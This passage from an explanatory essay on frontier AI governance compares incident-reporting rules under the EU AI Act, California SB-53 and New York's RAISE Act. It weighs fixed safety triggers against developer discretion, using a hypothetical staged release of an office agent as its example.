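| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Reduce an unacceptable risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | What risk is acceptable, and which measurements show it |
| California SB-53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Follow the published framework | The thresholds and responses in the framework |
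| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Follow the published framework | The thresholds and responses in the framework |

All three therefore leave the trigger levels largely to the developer. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California, a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues think the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. In the deterrence calculation, a $1 million fine with a 20% chance of discovery gives an expected fine of $200,000, less than half of what the office agent's company would earn by ignoring its trigger.

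The two American laws also deal mainly with catastrophes, which they define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A leaked payroll file is far below that level, as are most of the failures that can be counted during a staged release.

A company may also make some of its commitments outside the documents it prepares for regulators. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet Californian and European requirements and covers how the company detects, investigates and reports incidents. OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Regulators may find those practices harder to enforce.

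Amodei now wants legislation to go further by requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and by limiting the speed of AI development. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that a company's good example can substitute for legislation. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, and writes that the company only sometimes does the right thing when it goes against its own interests.

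### The case for discretion

A rule agreed in advance can be wrong. Much of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were theoretical, and in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework. A developer that followed an outdated rule exactly might stop a harmless system or miss a new danger. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that developers should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than delay for a fixed period, and that nobody can know beforehand how long meeting the standard will take.

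Strict enforcement can also give companies a reason to make vaguer promises. If a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, committing to a precise trigger level is legally riskier than promising to act "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be pragmatic while the technical questions remain unsettled.

OpenAI's halt in September supports this case, because the company used its discretion to stop far more work than its rule for flagged activity required. But Anthropic used the same freedom in February to give up a commitment. A developer can keep the discretion to be more cautious than its commitments require while restricting its discretion to abandon them.

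The office agent's company already lets any reviewer pause the agent. Managers would need an outside evaluator's written consent to restart the agent before it meets the agreed conditions, and they would have to publish their reasons. They could raise a trigger level only for a stage that has not yet begun. If the alarm in the fourth stage came from a broken grader and the evaluator took two days to confirm this, the company would lose $50,000 in revenue instead of the $500,000 it would lose in the full stop.
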